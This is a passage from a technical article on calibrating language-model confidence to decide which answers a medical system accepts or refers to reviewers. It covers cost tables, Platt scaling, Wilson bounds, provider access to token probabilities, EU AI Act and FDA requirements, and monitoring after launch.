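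| Confidence | Errors accepted | Answers referred | Cost | EURO at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 200 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.31 |
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 97% for 600 answers, 54.5% for 400 | 18 | 400 | 2,900 | 0.85 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The model that always states 95% is overconfident, and the system accepts all 200 of its errors. Replacing 95% with a calibrated 80% halves the cost because the system then refers every answer. The confidence in the third row is just as well calibrated, since it implies 582 + 218 = 800 right answers, but it also separates reliable answers from doubtful ones, which saves another 2,100.

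Subramani and colleagues' measure of usefulness, EURO, puts this cost on a scale from 0 to 1. Referring every right answer and accepting every wrong one would be the worst possible result, costing 14,000 and scoring 0. The threshold is 0.9 because accepting an error costs 45 more than referring it, while referring a right answer costs 5 more than accepting it.

Rescaling alone can sometimes achieve the whole saving. If the model's stated confidence in the third row had been 99% for one group and 95% for the other, the system would have accepted everything, at a cost of 10,000. Platt scaling with a slope of about 2 and an intercept of about −5.7 turns those values into 97% and 54.5%, which reduces the cost to 2,900. Rescaling couldn't have helped if the stated confidence had been 95% for both groups.

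Underconfidence also raises costs. Subramani and colleagues describe an estimator that assigns 75% confidence to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, but no answer reaches the 90% threshold, so the system refers every answer, which costs 5,000 instead of 1,000.

If a system needs only one fixed threshold, an engineer could skip calibration and choose the threshold with the lowest cost on labelled answers. Calibrated confidence is more useful when costs vary, because the same score can be used with different thresholds. If referring an answer costs 5, a wrong drug dose costs 500 and a wrong appointment letter costs 10, the system should refer doses with more than a 1% chance of error and letters with more than a 50% chance.

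### How medical systems have used confidence

Three medical studies from 2026 use confidence to decide which cases need another opinion. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model assigns cancer patients' treatments to lines of therapy, which are successive courses of treatment, and physicians check some of the assignments. The method estimates confidence from how physicians judged similar cases and how much they agreed. Physicians then review the patients whose assignments have the least support, and the model receives their decisions as precedents.

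In a simulation, the method reached a remaining error rate of 5% with 28% less review than the model's own stated confidence required and 46% less than random review. If random review required checking 100 patients, stated confidence would require 75 and the method 54. Ranking cases by stated confidence therefore saved some review, and using evidence from outside the model saved nearly as much again.

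A second system, in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), runs on a hospital's own computers. It has three tiers: a single run of the agent, a check for consistency over five runs, and full deferral to clinicians. It calibrates on local cases and uses a lower bound to decide whether automatic acceptance is safe. The Wilson bound allows for the luck of a small sample. For an accuracy of $\hat p$ on *n* cases, the one-sided 95% version is

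$$L=\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.645$$

If the required accuracy is 90%, a group with 97 right answers out of 100 passes because the lower bound on its accuracy is 0.927. A group with 29 right out of 30 has almost the same accuracy but fails because its smaller sample lowers the bound to 0.864. The study simulated these decisions on past cases and did not measure how long clinicians' reviews take, so a hospital can't use it to estimate its own cost of referral.

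*ConfTriage* (2026) sorts lung nodules by their risk of cancer. A general language model resolved 76.5% of cases on its own, and a specialist model handled the rest, where the first model had low confidence. The combined F1 score was 0.882. F1 weights missed cancers and false alarms equally, so it doesn't measure how good the system's decisions are when a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm.

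All three systems use the model's outputs or outside evidence, although a hospital that runs its own model could probably also read or change the model's activations. Internal calibration interventions appear to have no documented medical or legal deployments, and researchers have mostly tested them on trivia, exam questions and mathematics.

### What access the provider allows

An organisation that runs an open model can use any of the methods, but a customer of a closed model receives only text and sometimes token probabilities. Access to those probabilities has become more limited.

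Google introduced token probabilities (logprobs) on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Developers later reported on Google's forum that requests to Gemini 3 models had stopped working from one day to the next (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). In another thread, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return token probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer in the first thread had lost them on version 2.5 as well.

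OpenAI still lets customers request the probability of each output token and of up to 20 alternatives, according to its *Create chat completion* page, but support may differ for newer reasoning models. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got token probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, though requests for more than one alternative often caused server errors. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels got an empty list instead of probabilities whenever the model had to answer in a fixed JSON format.

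These are informal reports and may already be out of date. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists "none" among the available levels of reasoning, with "medium" as the default, but does not cover token probabilities. Turning reasoning off to get these probabilities can also change the answers. An engineer who calibrates the model with reasoning off must also deploy it that way, or she will be calibrating a different system from the one people use.

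Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects temperatures below 1 and reduces higher ones to 1. This prevents the mismatch between calibration and deployment temperatures that Doula and Mühlhäuser found so damaging to coverage. A customer can still estimate confidence from repeated samples, but has to send a separate request for each.

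An engineer with access only to a model's text output is limited to rescaling a stated percentage, measuring agreement among sampled answers, or using outside evidence, as in the cancer study.

Vendors also retire closed models. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. Any correction fitted to that version will then need refitting on a successor.

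### How many labels are available, and how old they are

Only labels from the current version of the whole system count toward the calibration set. Suppose experts label 20 random answers a week and a developer rewrites the prompt every month. If they have to grade the free-text answers again after each change, the set never grows beyond about 80 answers. That may be enough for Platt scaling, but not for histogram binning or separate corrections for many groups.

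Graders' mistakes also matter most near the threshold. Many developers use a second language model to grade answers, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that such judges may let unsafe outputs pass without human review. Suppose 13% of the answers in a group are wrong and the judge misses a quarter of those errors. The measured error rate is then 9.75%, so a group that should go to reviewers falls just within the 10% limit. Experts should therefore label at least a random sample of the answers, especially those near the threshold.

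### Whether a program or a person reads the confidence

A model's wording can affect a person's judgement, but not a program that reads a score. *ConfTriage* cautions that a language model's words can persuade even when they are wrong, and recommends auditing verbalised confidence and providing a way to send cases back to a human reader.

In the cost example, suppose confident wording makes the reviewer miss 30% of the errors sent to her. Referring an answer then costs 5 + 0.3 × 50*e*, so referral is cheaper only when the chance of error exceeds 14.3%. For the model in the third row, the system still refers the same 400 answers, 182 of which are wrong. The reviewer misses about 55 of them, which raises the total cost from 2,900 to 5,630.

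Better wording could therefore save as much as better discrimination. Reducing the missed share from 30% to 10% would save 1,820 per 1,000 answers. The developer should test with intended users whether displaying the corrected confidence, rewriting the text or steering the model makes them most accurate.

### Whether the task needs a stated error rate or better discrimination

If a contract or safety policy sets a maximum error rate, an engineer should add a conformal threshold or a binomial test and check important groups of patients separately.

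If the system still refers too many cases after she has calibrated the score, the cause is usually poor discrimination. If she has access to the model's activations, she should try a probe first and add an intervention only if the two together beat the probe alone. Without that access, past decisions on similar cases can help.

### Speed, upkeep and outside checks

Platt scaling and probes add almost no computation, while repeated sampling multiplies it. Steering with a fixed vector is also fast, but the organisation has to maintain software that can alter activations while the model runs. Fine-tuning the weights, as Nikas and colleagues do with DART, avoids the need for such software.

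With a table of scores and outcomes, an outside auditor can refit the two parameters of Platt scaling and reproduce every corrected value. To reproduce an internal intervention, she needs the model's weights, the vectors or coefficients used, and the exact software. She can still measure the altered model's calibration from its outputs, but she must also check whether the intervention changed anything besides confidence, such as the reasons the model gives for an answer.

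The table summarises these conditions.

| Situation | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider supplies only text | Rescale the stated confidence or measure agreement among samples | Logits and activations are out of reach |
| The provider supplies token probabilities | Apply temperature or Platt scaling to them | They give a finer score than a rounded percentage |
| The organisation runs the model itself | Try rescaling, then a probe, then an intervention | Each step adds upkeep and needs to justify it |
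| Only a few dozen current labels exist | Fit one or two parameters | A more flexible fit may follow chance errors |
| A program reads the score | Rescale it or use a probe | The model's wording has no effect |
| A person reads the answer | Show the corrected confidence, and rewrite or steer the text if it conflicts | Firm wording can mislead the reader |
| A contract sets a maximum error rate | Add a conformal threshold or a binomial test | A corrected score alone carries no such limit |
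| Right and wrong answers have similar scores | Use a probe, fine-tuning or outside evidence | Rescaling cannot separate equal scores |
| Answers must arrive quickly | Avoid repeated sampling | It multiplies the computation |
| The model or prompt changes often | Prefer Platt scaling | Refitting takes little work once labels exist |
| An outsider must reproduce the correction | Prefer Platt scaling or binning | A table of scores and outcomes is enough |

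### Combining methods in the right order

An engineer can combine several methods, but each fitted step depends on the output of the steps before it. She should first choose any internal intervention, then fix the weights and their numerical precision, the steering vector and its strength, the prompt, and the reasoning and sampling settings. Next, she runs this fixed system on fresh labelled questions and fits the calibrator to the results. Finally, with the calibrator fixed, she sets the conformal or acceptance threshold on another labelled set.

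Changing the steering afterwards voids the fit. Suppose the steered model states 80% confidence for a group of answers, of which 71% are right. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5 makes the correction:

$$\sigma(1.386-0.5)=0.71$$

If someone later strengthens the steering and the same answers come out at 60%, the old calibrator gives

$$\sigma(0.405-0.5)=0.48$$

The answers are no less accurate, but the corrected confidence is now 23 percentage points too low. A system that accepted this group of answers at a threshold of 70% would start referring all of them to a reviewer. Weakening the steering instead could lead the system to accept answers it should have referred.

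Li and colleagues altered only layers after the one their probe reads, because changing earlier layers would alter the probe's input and could make its estimate unreliable. Fine-tuning may change every layer, so an engineer who combines it with a probe should fine-tune first, then train the probe on the fine-tuned model.

If fixed steering acts only like the intercept in Platt scaling, fitting Platt scaling afterwards makes the steering redundant. Platt scaling leaves split conformal sets unchanged, so an engineer who uses those sets needs it only if people or other programs will also use the confidence.

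### What the EU AI Act and the FDA ask for

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets no numerical standard for calibration. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. Neither article requires a system to report its confidence in each answer.

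Article 14 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage and helping judges interpret the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The Act as originally adopted put many medical devices in this second category.

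Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system already on the market can take on the duties of its provider. Whether an intervention counts as substantial depends mainly on whether the original assessment planned for it and whether it affects compliance. A hospital that wants to steer or fine-tune a purchased system should settle that question first. The same question could arise for a post-hoc method that changes which patients a clinician sees.

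In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose any thresholds and calibrated the model's output, report the statistical uncertainty of their performance results, and examine performance in relevant patient groups. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft doesn't favour post-hoc methods over internal ones.

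The FDA's separate guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, is useful for recalibration. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. For example, a plan could include refitting Platt scaling on new cases, with a fixed test that each refit must pass.

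### Testing, monitoring and withdrawal

Before launch, the organisation should write down its costs, its acceptance threshold and the highest error rate it will tolerate. It should then test the frozen system once on labelled cases not used to build it. The report should compare the cost of the resulting decisions with the costs of using a constant forecast and of referring every case. A correction isn't ready for use if it costs more than referring every case, even if its ECE is low.

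The next step is what *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* calls a silent-mode evaluation. The system processes real cases, but clinicians don't see its output and it doesn't affect care. Because clinicians handle every case as usual, the organisation can compare the model's answers with their decisions on both easy and hard cases. A silent test can't show how clinicians react to the model's wording or confidence, so the organisation needs a prospective trial to find that out.

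After launch, reviewers see every referred answer, but they also need to check a random sample of the accepted ones. In the cost example, the accepted group has an error rate of 3%, and accepting answers is no longer worthwhile once that rate reaches 10%. A clinic could, for example, audit 50 accepted answers a week and raise an alarm if at least five are wrong.

| True error rate among accepted answers | Chance of an alarm each week |
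|---|---|
| 3% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 98% |

This gives about one false alarm a year. If the error rate rises to 10%, the audit has an 8% chance of missing it three weeks in a row. A smaller clinic could add up its results over several weeks, but it would then respond more slowly.

Some warning signs can be spotted without labelled data. If the system normally accepts 60% of its answers and suddenly accepts 80%, either the cases or the software must have changed. The organisation should also run a fixed set of test questions after every update and compare the confidences with the old ones. A provider can change or remove a feature without much warning, as happened to the developers who lost access to Gemini's token probabilities.

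An alarm should trigger a fixed response. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* calls for continuing to monitor errors among accepted cases, and recalibrating or returning to full deferral when needed. In the cost example, full deferral costs 5,000 per 1,000 answers. If the error rate among accepted answers rose to 20%, continuing to accept them would bring the total to 8,000, with 6,000 for those errors and 2,000 for the usual referrals.

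Full deferral also raises reviews from 400 to 1,000 per 1,000 answers, so the organisation needs either enough reviewers for two and a half times the usual load or a rule for which cases can wait. Before it resumes automatic acceptance, it should find out what changed, refit the calibrator and threshold on current cases, and repeat the test on fresh ones.
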